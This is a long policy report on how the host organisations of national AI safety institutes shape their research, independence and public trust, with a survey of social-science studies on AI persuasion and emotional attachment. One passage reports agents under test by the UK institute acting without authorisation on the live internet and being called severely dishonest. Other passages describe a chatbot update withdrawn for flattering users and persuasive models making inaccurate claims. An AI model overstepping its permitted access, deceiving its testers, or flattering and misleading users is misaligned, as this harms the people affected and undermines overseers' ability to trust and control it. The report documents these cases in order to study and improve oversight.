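NPL's expertise in measurement is useful because AI evaluators often report a score without saying how reliable it is. Suppose a model completes 80 of 100 hacking tasks. If the tasks are a fair sample of many similar ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 71 to 87 per cent. A rival that completes 85 is not clearly better at hacking, and a minister should not treat it as more dangerous on that evidence. Measurement specialists routinely calculate this uncertainty. They also ask what a test measures and whether another laboratory would get the same result. A social-science department could do this too, but it would be less likely to have the secure computers needed to run a hacking test.

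Laboratories and computing matter most for testing agents, which need an environment where they can act without reaching real systems. South Korea's institute has worked on sandboxes and large-scale testing software, and Japan's has tested how well models write attack code. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, averaged 2.80 out of 16, against 5.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Teams without security engineers would struggle to design such a test or notice when it had gone wrong.

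A technical host also has credibility with the engineers whose products it tests. ETRI reported that one of its researchers first proposed an international standard on testing AI, and staff of Japan's institute help run the national committee on AI standards. OpenAI signed a cooperation agreement with South Korea's institute at ETRI's Seoul office, according to Digital Today, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed memoranda with Japan's institute. The companies may simply want good relations with governments, so these agreements are weak evidence that they respect the hosts. Still, an engineer is more likely to accept an unfavorable result from people who can show how to reproduce it.

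### The host and the minister's mandate

The table compares the four hosts with the work and plans their bodies have made public.

| Body and host | Main subjects in 2025 and 2026 | Little or no published work on |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's institute, ETRI | Weapons, loss of human oversight, hacking, deepfakes, data leaks | Users' health and emotional dependence |
| Japan's institute, IPA | Product safety, bias, misinformation, security, healthcare software | Health outcomes among users |
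| Singapore's institute, Nanyang Technological University | Languages and cultures, bias, data leaks by agents | Weapons; completed studies of social effects |
| UK Centre for AI Measurement, NPL | Measurement methods and AI assurance | Any particular risk, so far |

All four have concentrated more on systems than on the people who use them, but this does not prove that their hosts caused this. In Britain the government defined the work as a measurement programme and awarded it to NPL without competition. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* cites "technical reasons" and a lack of reasonable alternatives. The centre therefore resembles its host partly because of the government's choice. The emphasis on industry also came from ministers. NPL quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as hoping the centre would help speed up the adoption of AI.

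Japan's institute is a better test because its mandate has changed while its host has stayed the same. The government's December 2025 AI plan called for doubling the institute's staff and for more technical evaluation of models. *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, in the Japan Herald, reported that a draft revision in June 2026 put more weight on AI-enabled cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. Until then the institute had mainly been making what it calls a "yardstick" for AI safety. It now intends to use that yardstick to evaluate models itself. It also did not need a new host to move into education, where the risks it lists include emotional dependence.

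Singapore's case also suggests that the mandate influences what an institute studies more than the host does. If the host centre had followed only its own research habits, it would probably have concentrated on encryption and privacy. IMDA, which is responsible for the institute's policy and international work, has wanted AI testing to cover Asian languages and cultures, and the institute has made them a main subject. The institute's tests for data leaks are closer to the centre's older interests, so the host may have had some influence there.

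Ministers seem less likely to have determined the methods. South Korea's law does not require the institute to study politics through keyword networks, and Japan's broad definition of safety does not require healthcare work to take the form of a guide for product developers. The simplest explanation is that staff and their partners used methods they already knew. Time pressure may also have contributed, since a benchmark takes weeks and a study of schoolchildren can take a year, whoever the host is.

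A government could keep a technical host and still get research on people, but adding a subject to the host's mandate may not be enough. If the government asks for work on emotional dependence, it may receive a benchmark that scores chatbots' replies to invented messages. To learn what happens to users, it would do better to ask explicitly for a study with human participants and fund people who can run one.

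## How the host affects trust and independence

A body also takes on its host's reputation. When a government puts a new AI safety institute in a measurement laboratory, most people know nothing about the institute and judge it by their opinion of the laboratory. That opinion matters because most institutes have no power to give orders. A company that delays a release on an institute's advice does so because it accepts the institute's right to judge the model, or fears that others do.

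Political scientists call this acceptance "legitimacy", and it is different from being right. Even if a company's own testers correctly conclude that its new model is safe, many people will not believe them.

### Input, throughput and output

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people having a say in a decision, for example through elections or consultations, while output legitimacy comes from the decision's results. Few citizens have any say over interest rates, but many accept a central bank's authority as long as prices stay fairly stable.

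Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, added a third source in a 2013 article on the European Union. She called it throughput, the quality of the process between input and output. It covers whether officials work competently and openly, answer for their decisions and listen to the people affected.

An institute that tests whether chatbots encourage eating disorders gains input legitimacy if patients and parents help decide what to test. It gains throughput legitimacy if it treats every company alike and publishes its methods, and output legitimacy if fewer people become ill.

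Schmidt argued that only some of these sources can make up for others. Good results and public say can each partly make up for a lack of the other. Good procedure can't make up for a lack of either, but visible bias or secrecy can damage trust in everything else. This is difficult for AI safety bodies because voters don't choose their staff and their successes are hard to see. When a warning leads a company to fix a dangerous model, the harm never occurs. Procedure is what these bodies can most easily show people, and a host can help or hinder it, for instance by allowing or forbidding publication.

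### What companies, ministers, scientists and the public want

Companies mainly want competent testers who keep secrets. Some AI labs told ICFG, a European think tank, that they chose to work with the UK institute because it did the best work. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that they care more about competence than about who hosts the institute. A host with security links can also be useful to them, because state institutes have access to national security information that the labs lack, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. Companies find a regulator harder to accept as a host, because a company that hands over an unreleased model may worry that the regulator will later fine it for what the tests reveal. The German institute may face this worry, since one of its two hosts helps enforce the AI Act.

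Ministers want quick, private advice, while other scientists want to read the methods and repeat the tests. Most of the public will never read an evaluation, so they have to judge it by who carried it out and who paid for it.

The entries in the table are judgements about what each kind of host is likely to supply.

| Host | AI companies | Ministers | Other scientists | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
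| Standards laboratory | Technical skill, no power to punish | Reliable figures, less policy advice | Published, repeatable methods | A neutral name, though few people know it |
| Ministry | A direct line to decision-makers | Fast, private advice | Depends on freedom to publish | As much trust as the government has |
| Cybersecurity agency | Information about threats | Advice on attacks | Little they can check | Competence on security, but much secrecy |
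| Regulator | A risk of penalties | Powers to act on findings | Depends on its technical staff | Somebody who can stop a product |
| University | Expertise, less experience with secrets | Slower advice, harder to direct | Publication and peer review | Distance from government and often from industry |

A standards laboratory looks like the safest compromise, and the United States chose one.

### Why the United States chose NIST

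The Biden administration put its AI safety institute in NIST in 2023, and the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), an official committee of outside experts, approved of the choice. NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) praised NIST's global reputation for setting standards that others accept, and called NIST a "neutral, independent federal agency". But the committee thought reputation would not be enough. It wanted secure funding for full-time researchers and computing, warned against leaving sensitive work to the volunteers in the institute's consortium, and asked for research on how AI affects people and society.

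Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, gave similar reasons in a CSIS interview, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She mentioned NIST's Nobel Prizes, its long history of basic research and its guide to managing AI risks, which organisations around the world use. She also thought it helped that the institute was not a regulator. In a conversation transcribed by PDIS, a digital innovation team in Taiwan's government, one speaker added that people do not see NIST as partisan.

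But NIST is less independent than the committee's description suggests. It is part of the Department of Commerce, which is led by a presidential appointee. Reich (2025) explained in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that Congress had never authorised or funded the AI safety institute at NIST, so the department paid for it out of "couch change". Reich, a political philosopher who worked at the institute until January 2025, cost the government nothing because he was on loan from Stanford University. He hoped the institute's focus on national security would protect it, since any administration would want to know whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon.

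### The renaming of 2025

He was partly right. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures for regulating advanced AI, but the institute survived. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US centre) and stay in NIST. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

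People disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece on the Harvard Kennedy School's website, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the core mission continued under a new name with support from both parties.

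The department's list of tasks supports both readings. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with companies and test models for risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. But it would also assess foreign competitors' AI, serve as industry's main contact in government and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The advisory committee had wanted the same host to study how AI affects the people who use it, but none of the tasks covered this.

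The new tasks also affected how much outsiders could trust the results. In 2025 the centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American ones. The finding may well be correct, but scientists abroad have some reason to be suspicious because the centre's official mission includes promoting American industry. NIST's reputation for careful measurement helps reassure them only if they can check the methods.

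### Directors, reports and the White House in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, then replaced him almost at once with Chris Fall. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official said only that it had decided to go in another direction. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cited a Washington Post report that Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Having worked for an AI company can create a conflict of interest, but it is also one of the main ways to learn the work. Fall resigned within a few months, and the director of NIST took over as acting head.

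In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal article. The centre was expected to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. At about the same time, Trump issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) read these as a more cautious approach to advanced AI. So the government may have come to value the centre's testing more at the same time as outsiders lost the chance to check it.

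Members of Congress from both parties tried to strengthen the centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it. A few days later the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter from the senator, a Republican, asking the White House to let the centre publish again where possible. He argued that its research helps American developers.

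On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on "Super Intelligence", his preferred term for AI. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord came with a White House task force under the director of national intelligence. Daws (2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*) reported that he may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards, which is close to work NIST already does.

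The centre got another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still has a part in the government's plans for testing models before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Citing The Information, Reuters reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help run the centre.

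ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from November, described the new reporting line as informal. Critics feared that officials might soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It could use the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the UK institute's. In an October letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds asked for the centre to have the budget, expertise and capacity to test models independently.

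### How much protection NIST gave

The centre officially stayed at NIST throughout, but its name changed twice, and its mission, leadership, freedom to publish and effective chain of command also changed. A respected technical host therefore gave it little protection from political change. NIST's reputation may have helped the centre survive, but the centre's focus on national security and lack of regulatory powers could explain its survival equally well.

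The UK institute is a useful comparison because it has less formal protection. It sits inside a ministry, and in 2024 a Labour government replaced the Conservative one that had founded it. The new government renamed the institute and put more weight on security, but the institute kept a large budget and has continued to publish evaluations, including unwelcome ones. The comparison suggests that how a body fares depends more on what ministers want, and on what the law stops them from doing, than on the kind of organisation that houses it, though two countries with such different politics can't settle the question.

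To protect the body's independence, a statute could give it a legal right to publish, which reputation cannot, as well as its own budget line and a director with a fixed term. Wählisch recommends stable funding and openly stated research priorities for the German institute for the same reason. A government could still leave a post empty or request very little money for the body, but it would have to do so in public, and opponents could point to the law.

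### Testing by permission

Institutes also depend on the companies they test. Most have no legal right to see an unreleased model, so a company can refuse access, delay it or offer less than the testers need. Wählisch points out that an institute that criticises a company too strongly may put later access at risk. A company can also mention government testing in its own reports without saying what the testers found. In 2024, Tech Policy Press described a related fear that close ties with industry could lead to "regulatory capture", in which an official body comes to serve the firms it is meant to watch.

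*Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI in society, made the most detailed criticism of the early UK arrangement. It noted reports that three of the four major developers had not given the UK's AI safety institute the early access it had requested. Testers who did get access could usually only send prompts to a model, without seeing its training data. A company might also change the model after the test, so the public would use a version nobody outside the company had examined.

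The Ada Lovelace Institute also objected to what the tests were meant to measure. A model by itself has no fixed level of safety, because the danger depends on the product built on it and on the people using it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the UK institute to work with sector regulators, and a law that could force companies to provide models and data and could block dangerous releases. It drew a comparison with medicines, which a regulator can keep off the market. It estimated that effective safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that industry might have to pay part of this.

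The UK institute's stated position answers some of these complaints. Kore and Dhawan report that it describes itself as an independent evaluator and keeps some methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare their models for the test. It does not certify models as safe, so it can fairly say that nobody should read its results as certification. Its position does not answer the complaint about access. The institute's involvement in the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026 suggests that access has improved in at least some cases, but it still depends on the company's consent.

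Companies have reasons to cooperate. Reich thought that voluntary testing served their interests, because they could say that they were not assessing their own products and might be better protected if something went wrong. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. The same motive creates a risk, because companies would like their customers to see an official stamp of safety, and Reich worried that people would mistake a few narrow tests for one.

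Outside auditors have a similar problem if the companies choose them. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. The objection overlooks the work of state institutes, but it is a fair warning about the White House accord. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The federation proposes a separate organisation to accredit and fund evaluators.

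The host makes little difference to a safety body's access to AI companies. A skilled team may get better access than a weak one, but neither NIST nor a university can compel a company to cooperate. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, noted reports that the British government planned to make the companies' promises legally binding and to turn the UK institute into an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. The UK institute is still part of the ministry.

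### Who checks the tester

In July 2026, AI agents that the UK institute was testing acted without authorisation on the live internet, which shows that testers need oversight too. The institute had switched off some safeguards because agents in a restricted setting may not show everything they can do. It later said no harm resulted.

The institute responded well. It disclosed the incident, began to change its testing practices, and in October published a further investigation into why the model acted as it did. Anthropic, which made the model, published its own assessment and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

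Both of these accounts came from organisations that could be blamed for what happened. The institute had failed to watch the agents, and the company had built the model that misbehaved. Neither seems to have hidden anything important, but outsiders largely have to take this on trust. Wählisch proposes that Germany scrutinise its institute as closely as the institute scrutinises companies, with continuous monitoring during tests and an independent review of serious incidents.

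Other risky fields already separate oversight from the people doing the work. Britain has a separate branch of government to investigate air accidents, so airlines don't investigate themselves, and a hospital needs an ethics committee's approval before it tries a new drug on patients. An AI agent loose on the internet can affect people who never agreed to take part in a test. An institute could ask an outside panel to approve its riskiest tests in advance and to investigate when one goes wrong. Some of the panel's members would need to understand computer security, and none could work for the institute or the company.

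The incident also shows why freedom to publish matters for trust. The public learned of it because the institute could disclose it. If something similar happened at the US centre under its current restrictions, outsiders might not hear about it.

### Whom the public trusts

Few people have heard of AI safety institutes, so pollsters usually ask about broader kinds of organisation. For *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. At least three quarters had some confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop and govern AI in the public interest. About a third had little or no confidence in governments or companies. The result for defence organisations suggests that a security host would not necessarily put the public off.

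In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, about seven in ten American adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems. Smaller shares chose the government or the companies themselves.

In a 2025 British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, more than three quarters of respondents wanted the government or independent regulators, rather than companies alone, to oversee AI safety. Nearly nine in ten thought it important that the authorities be able to stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product, a power most AI safety institutes lack.

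People in these surveys favour independence and expertise, but their answers don't show which host is best. A respondent could see a NIST scientist as an independent expert or as part of the government. People who say they trust universities may be thinking of the professors they have met, and might feel differently about a university institute funded by an AI company. The polls do suggest that a government would gain little public trust by moving testers closer to the president or a minister.

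### More disciplines or more public say

An institute with psychologists, doctors and sociologists would probably do some of its work better than one made up only of engineers, which would help its output legitimacy. For example, a psychologist might notice that a test of emotional dependence measures only how friendly a chatbot sounds. Staff from different fields can also improve the institute's procedures, because they question different assumptions.

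A psychologist on the institute's staff does not represent the public. She is not elected, and she may have no more in common with a lonely teenager than an engineer does. Hiring her gives teenagers and their parents no say over which harms the institute studies or how much risk is acceptable. Those are partly questions of value, and experts in any discipline can disagree with the public about them.

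To give the public a say, an institute could put people without technical training on the committee that sets its priorities. It could also bring together a few dozen randomly chosen residents for several weekends, give them evidence and ask for recommendations. The US institute's consortium was a step in this direction, but its members were organisations with the time and staff to attend, so patients without an association to represent them were left out.

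Participation does not guarantee acceptance. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found in a series of experiments that people's willingness to accept a decision depended much more on whether they liked the outcome than on how the decision was made. A well-run citizens' panel is unlikely to console a parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot. Participation can also do damage if it is only for show, because residents who give up three weekends and then hear nothing may trust the institute less than before.

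The two reforms can support each other. Social scientists know how to choose a representative group and keep a confident few from dominating the discussion, and engineers can explain what a model can do. The institute's leaders would still have to say in advance which decisions the public can influence, and afterwards publish which recommendations they followed and why they rejected the rest. They could do this in a standards laboratory, a ministry or a university, provided the host let them publish.

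## What social scientists contribute

Psychologists, sociologists, economists, political scientists and anthropologists study how people think and behave, alone and in groups. Researchers have given three main reasons why AI safety needs them. First, AI companies train models on people's judgements, so someone needs to understand how people make those judgements. Second, many harms appear only when people use a system, so tests of the model alone will miss them. Third, deciding which harms deserve attention depends partly on values, which no technical test can settle. Each reason calls for different work, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

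### Training on human judgement

In *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that aligning advanced AI with human values depends on unanswered questions about human rationality, emotion and bias, and that only experiments can answer them.

The argument became practical in 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on the preferences of about 40 contractors. The contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI then adjusted the main model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. Any consistent mistake in the rankings can therefore pass into the finished product. If people tend to prefer flattery to criticism, the model learns to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users, and said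 it had paid too much attention to their short-term reactions.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading first reactions to an AI model can be. UK adults talked to a model every weekday for four weeks, and the researchers varied how much it behaved like a friend. After the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was four points. A company that collected ratings only after first conversations would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the friendly model a month later.

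Irving and Askell were especially interested in debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person who can't check the facts decides which is right. This works only if people are better at spotting bad arguments than the systems are at hiding them, which is a question about people. Irving and Askell suggested starting with human debaters, since the AI systems of 2019 argued too badly for a useful test. By 2024 the systems were good enough, and Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent without help. Reading comprehension is an easy case, though, and the result may not carry over to a dispute about whether code is safe.

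The argument covers less of AI training than it did in 2022. Companies now train models on mathematics and programming largely with automatic checks, and they use other models for some of the ranking. But companies cannot check automatically whether a chatbot gave good advice to somebody whose husband has just died, and people still write the rules that the ranking models follow. The argument matters more for a body that researches how to train models safely than for one that only tests them.

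### Harm that appears in use

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions about AI. They called for a sociotechnical approach, which treats safety as dependent on a model's users, organisations and setting as well as the model itself.

Later that year, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a plan for testing in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. Their framework has three layers, summarised in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among the people who label training data. Capability evaluation tests the technical parts of a system in isolation, including its outputs and training data. Human interaction evaluation examines what happens when particular people use the system for a particular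 purpose. Systemic impact evaluation looks at effects on society, institutions, the economy and the environment, some of which appear only when very many people use the system.

Evaluators can study the same risk at every layer. To study political persuasion at the first layer, they could ask a model for arguments against a tax and have experts mark them. At the second, they could let voters talk to the model and measure whether the voters change their minds. At the third, they might look for changes in polarisation or in trust in the news. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, because Weidinger and colleagues did not intend them as a sequence in which a model has to fail one test before anybody runs the next.

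Most tests of how AI influences people stay at the first layer. Anna Gausen of the UK institute explained why in a talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*. The easiest method is to check whether a model refuses requests to manipulate somebody. A more realistic one has the model hold a long conversation with a simulated user. Red-teaming by experts and monitoring of real chat logs take more effort, and the most demanding method is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign real people to different versions of a system and compare the results. The automated tests are worth having because institutes can repeat them for every new model. But whether an argument persuades depends on who reads it, what that person already believed and how long the conversation lasts, and a simulated user may be unrealistic in all these respects.

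The argument for including social scientists is weaker for some risks than for others. A flaw in a bank's software exists no matter who attacks it, so an institute can learn much of what it needs to know by testing in a closed computer environment. To assess persuasion or emotional dependence, it has to measure the effect on people.

### Choosing which risks to study

Officials from the US institute heard both this argument and the third one on 13 September 2024, at a session in Princeton before the international network's first meeting. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (Institute for Advanced Study, 2024) summarises the participants' comments. One said that "safety" applies to how a model interacts with people and its surroundings, and is not a property of the model itself. Others worried that evaluators would aim for arbitrary model-level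 thresholds and neglect safety practices elsewhere in the model's development and use.

The participants accepted that risks to national security and cybersecurity could be far-reaching. They also wanted the institute to cover harm from AI already in use, such as failures in water supply systems or bias in language models, which could grow if ignored. They asked for anthropologists and linguists on the testing teams, partly because a tester who misses the nuances of a language may also miss a phrasing that gets round a model's safeguards. Some also proposed including experts on surveillance and on the extraction of minerals and data, which would take an institute far from testing models.

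The people consulted were likely to favour a broad approach. The 15 organisations listed include universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and the National Fair Housing Alliance, but no AI company. Alondra Nelson moderated, so the session isn't independent support for the editorial she had written with Lazar. The session is better evidence of what this community wanted than of what experts in general believed.

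Suppose an institute can fund one new project. It could study the small chance that a model helps somebody start an epidemic, or the near certainty that chatbots give worse advice in minority languages. Engineers and biologists can estimate how likely each harm is and how many people it would affect, but they can't calculate how much weight to give an unlikely disaster relative to a present injustice. An institute that always studies whatever is easiest to measure is also making this choice, perhaps without noticing.

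In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe the two complaints behind much of this dispute. Some researchers in AI ethics, a field concerned with fairness, accountability and present harm, say that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent from people being hurt now. Some engineers reply that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model. A government that accepted both complaints would still have to decide how to divide its budget.

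Social scientists can find out who bears which harms, how people rank those harms, and what assumptions a test contains. But hiring them doesn't give the public a say in the choice, so the third argument is a better reason to consult the public than to hire social scientists. It is also the argument most open to the worry that a definition of safety that covers everything becomes too broad to be useful.

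### The persuasion experiments

The UK institute has gone furthest in the second kind of work, and its best-known example is on politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), a team from the institute, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT, ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 on what makes an AI model persuasive. *Science* published their paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in December 2025. The 76,977 participants were English-speaking adults in the UK, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

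Each participant saw a statement about a political issue, rated their agreement with it on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in their own words. Most then had a typed conversation with an AI model instructed to persuade them, while some read a single message written by a model. Afterwards they rated the statement again. The researchers compared the ratings with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

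The study covered 707 issues and 19 models, from small ones that anybody can download to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, then among the largest available. The researchers randomly assigned which model each participant talked to, whether it received personal information about them, and which of eight instructions it followed. These included presenting facts and evidence, telling stories, and drawing the participant out before arguing. Random assignment let the researchers identify what caused the differences in persuasion.

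The researchers also trained some models to persuade, using conversations from the experiments. In one method, a model learned to imitate 9,270 successful conversations. In the other, a second model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would persuade best, then picked one from 12 or 20 candidates at each turn.

On average, the AI conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side, so a rating that would otherwise have been 40 would be about 49. In the conversations that combined the most persuasive features, the shift was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first. The table shows how much individual changes mattered.

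| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power than the largest models then used | About 1.6 points more (a projection) |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024 | 3.5 points more |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 points more, among openly available models |
| Imitation of successful conversations | 0.3 points more, which could be chance |
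| Instructions to use facts and evidence | Up to 27 per cent more than a basic instruction |
| Personal information about the participant | Less than the effects of size, training for persuasion or instructions to use facts |

Some of these results would have surprised people who worry about AI propaganda. Tailoring messages to each voter had little effect, though many had expected the danger to come from it. A small open model trained to choose persuasive replies did at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group with little money could build a persuasive system and avoid the big companies' safeguards.

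The models persuaded mainly by offering a lot of information. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between conditions. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive conversations, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, because telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

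A language model with web search made these accuracy judgements for more than 466,000 claims. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) credited professional fact-checkers with this work in their press release, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, but the paper reports that two professionals checked a sample of 198 messages. Their ratings agreed well with the model's (correlation 0.84). This is good support for comparing conditions, though the sample came from a single model and individual claims could still be misjudged.

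The other main limits concern how far the results apply outside the experiment. Participants were paid to hold a political conversation with a chatbot, which few people would otherwise choose to do. They gave their main ratings straight after the conversation. When the researchers asked some participants again a month later, between a third and a half of the effect remained. A change in someone's rating also may not change how they vote.

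A follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, addressed some of these limits. It compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI produced almost 300 words immediately. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had by then had extra coaching. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so the effect isn't limited to survey answers.

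This research needed people who could design a survey experiment and people who could train and run language models. A body with only engineers could have built the persuasive models, but it might have been unable to measure how persuasive they were. The research also needed permission, and an Oxford ethics committee, an MIT committee and the UK institute's own research assurance board all reviewed the 2025 experiments.

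### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Kirk and colleagues used similar methods to study attachment. They changed the internal calculations of the model Llama 3.1 70B to create five versions ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. They assigned 2,028 adults to talk to a version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

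People who talked to the friendly versions became more attached to them, and were about six points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than people who talked to the cold versions. Yet they did not find the friendly versions more helpful, and over the month they came to feel less understood by the AI. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the distinction in addiction research between wanting and liking, since people can keep wanting something they like less and less. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

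The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that companies were making them friendlier. The typical 2025 model was already on the friendly side of neutral, and in the trial, attachment was strongest with moderately friendly versions. The scores alone would not have shown whether this trend mattered, but together with the trial they suggest that ordinary commercial models were moving towards the range that produces the most attachment.

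A month is short for a relationship, so researchers also need to follow people who choose to use these systems. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and did so again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people appeared to explain this.

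The users weren't randomly assigned to their companions, so the result doesn't prove that the companions caused the decline. People drifting away from friends for other reasons may turn to a chatbot for company. Only 439 people, or 37 per cent, answered the second survey, and the loneliest may have been the most or the least likely to reply. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people drop out. They also recorded zero use for 108 people who had given up chatbots, and got consistent results when they repeated the analysis without those people.

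The two studies make up for some of each other's weaknesses, since the trial can identify causes and the survey follows people's own habits for longer. A doctor could not use either one to decide whether a patient with depression should avoid such a service, because that would take a clinical study.

### How many people a study needs

Researchers have to decide how many participants to include before they start. Suppose an institute wants to know whether talking to a chatbot raises the share of people who believe a false rumour from 50 to 55 per cent. It plans two equal groups, one that talks to the chatbot and one that doesn't.

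Two conventions determine the size. The 5 per cent significance level means that if the chatbot has no effect, the researchers will wrongly report one only 5 per cent of the time. Power of 80 per cent means that if the rise of five points is real, they will detect it four times out of five. In the standard formula, these conventions appear as the numbers 1.96 and 0.84:

People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

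The study therefore needs about 3,120 people. If each takes 20 minutes and earns £12 an hour, paying them costs about £12,500 before the recruitment website's fees. An institute can afford one such study, but perhaps not one for every model and every rumour.

With only 200 people per group, the study would detect the same effect about one time in six. The institute would probably find nothing and might tell a minister that the chatbot was harmless. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a rise of 2.5 points would take about 6,270 per group. A rise of that size could still matter in a close election.

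People also drop out. A year-long study that kept only 37 per cent of its participants, as the Character.AI survey did, would have to start with about 4,200 people per group to finish with 1,560. One that kept 89 per cent, as Kirk and colleagues did in their four-week trial, could start with about 1,750. Skilled researchers can save a lot of money by keeping more people, which they do by paying them fairly, sending reminders and asking fewer questions.

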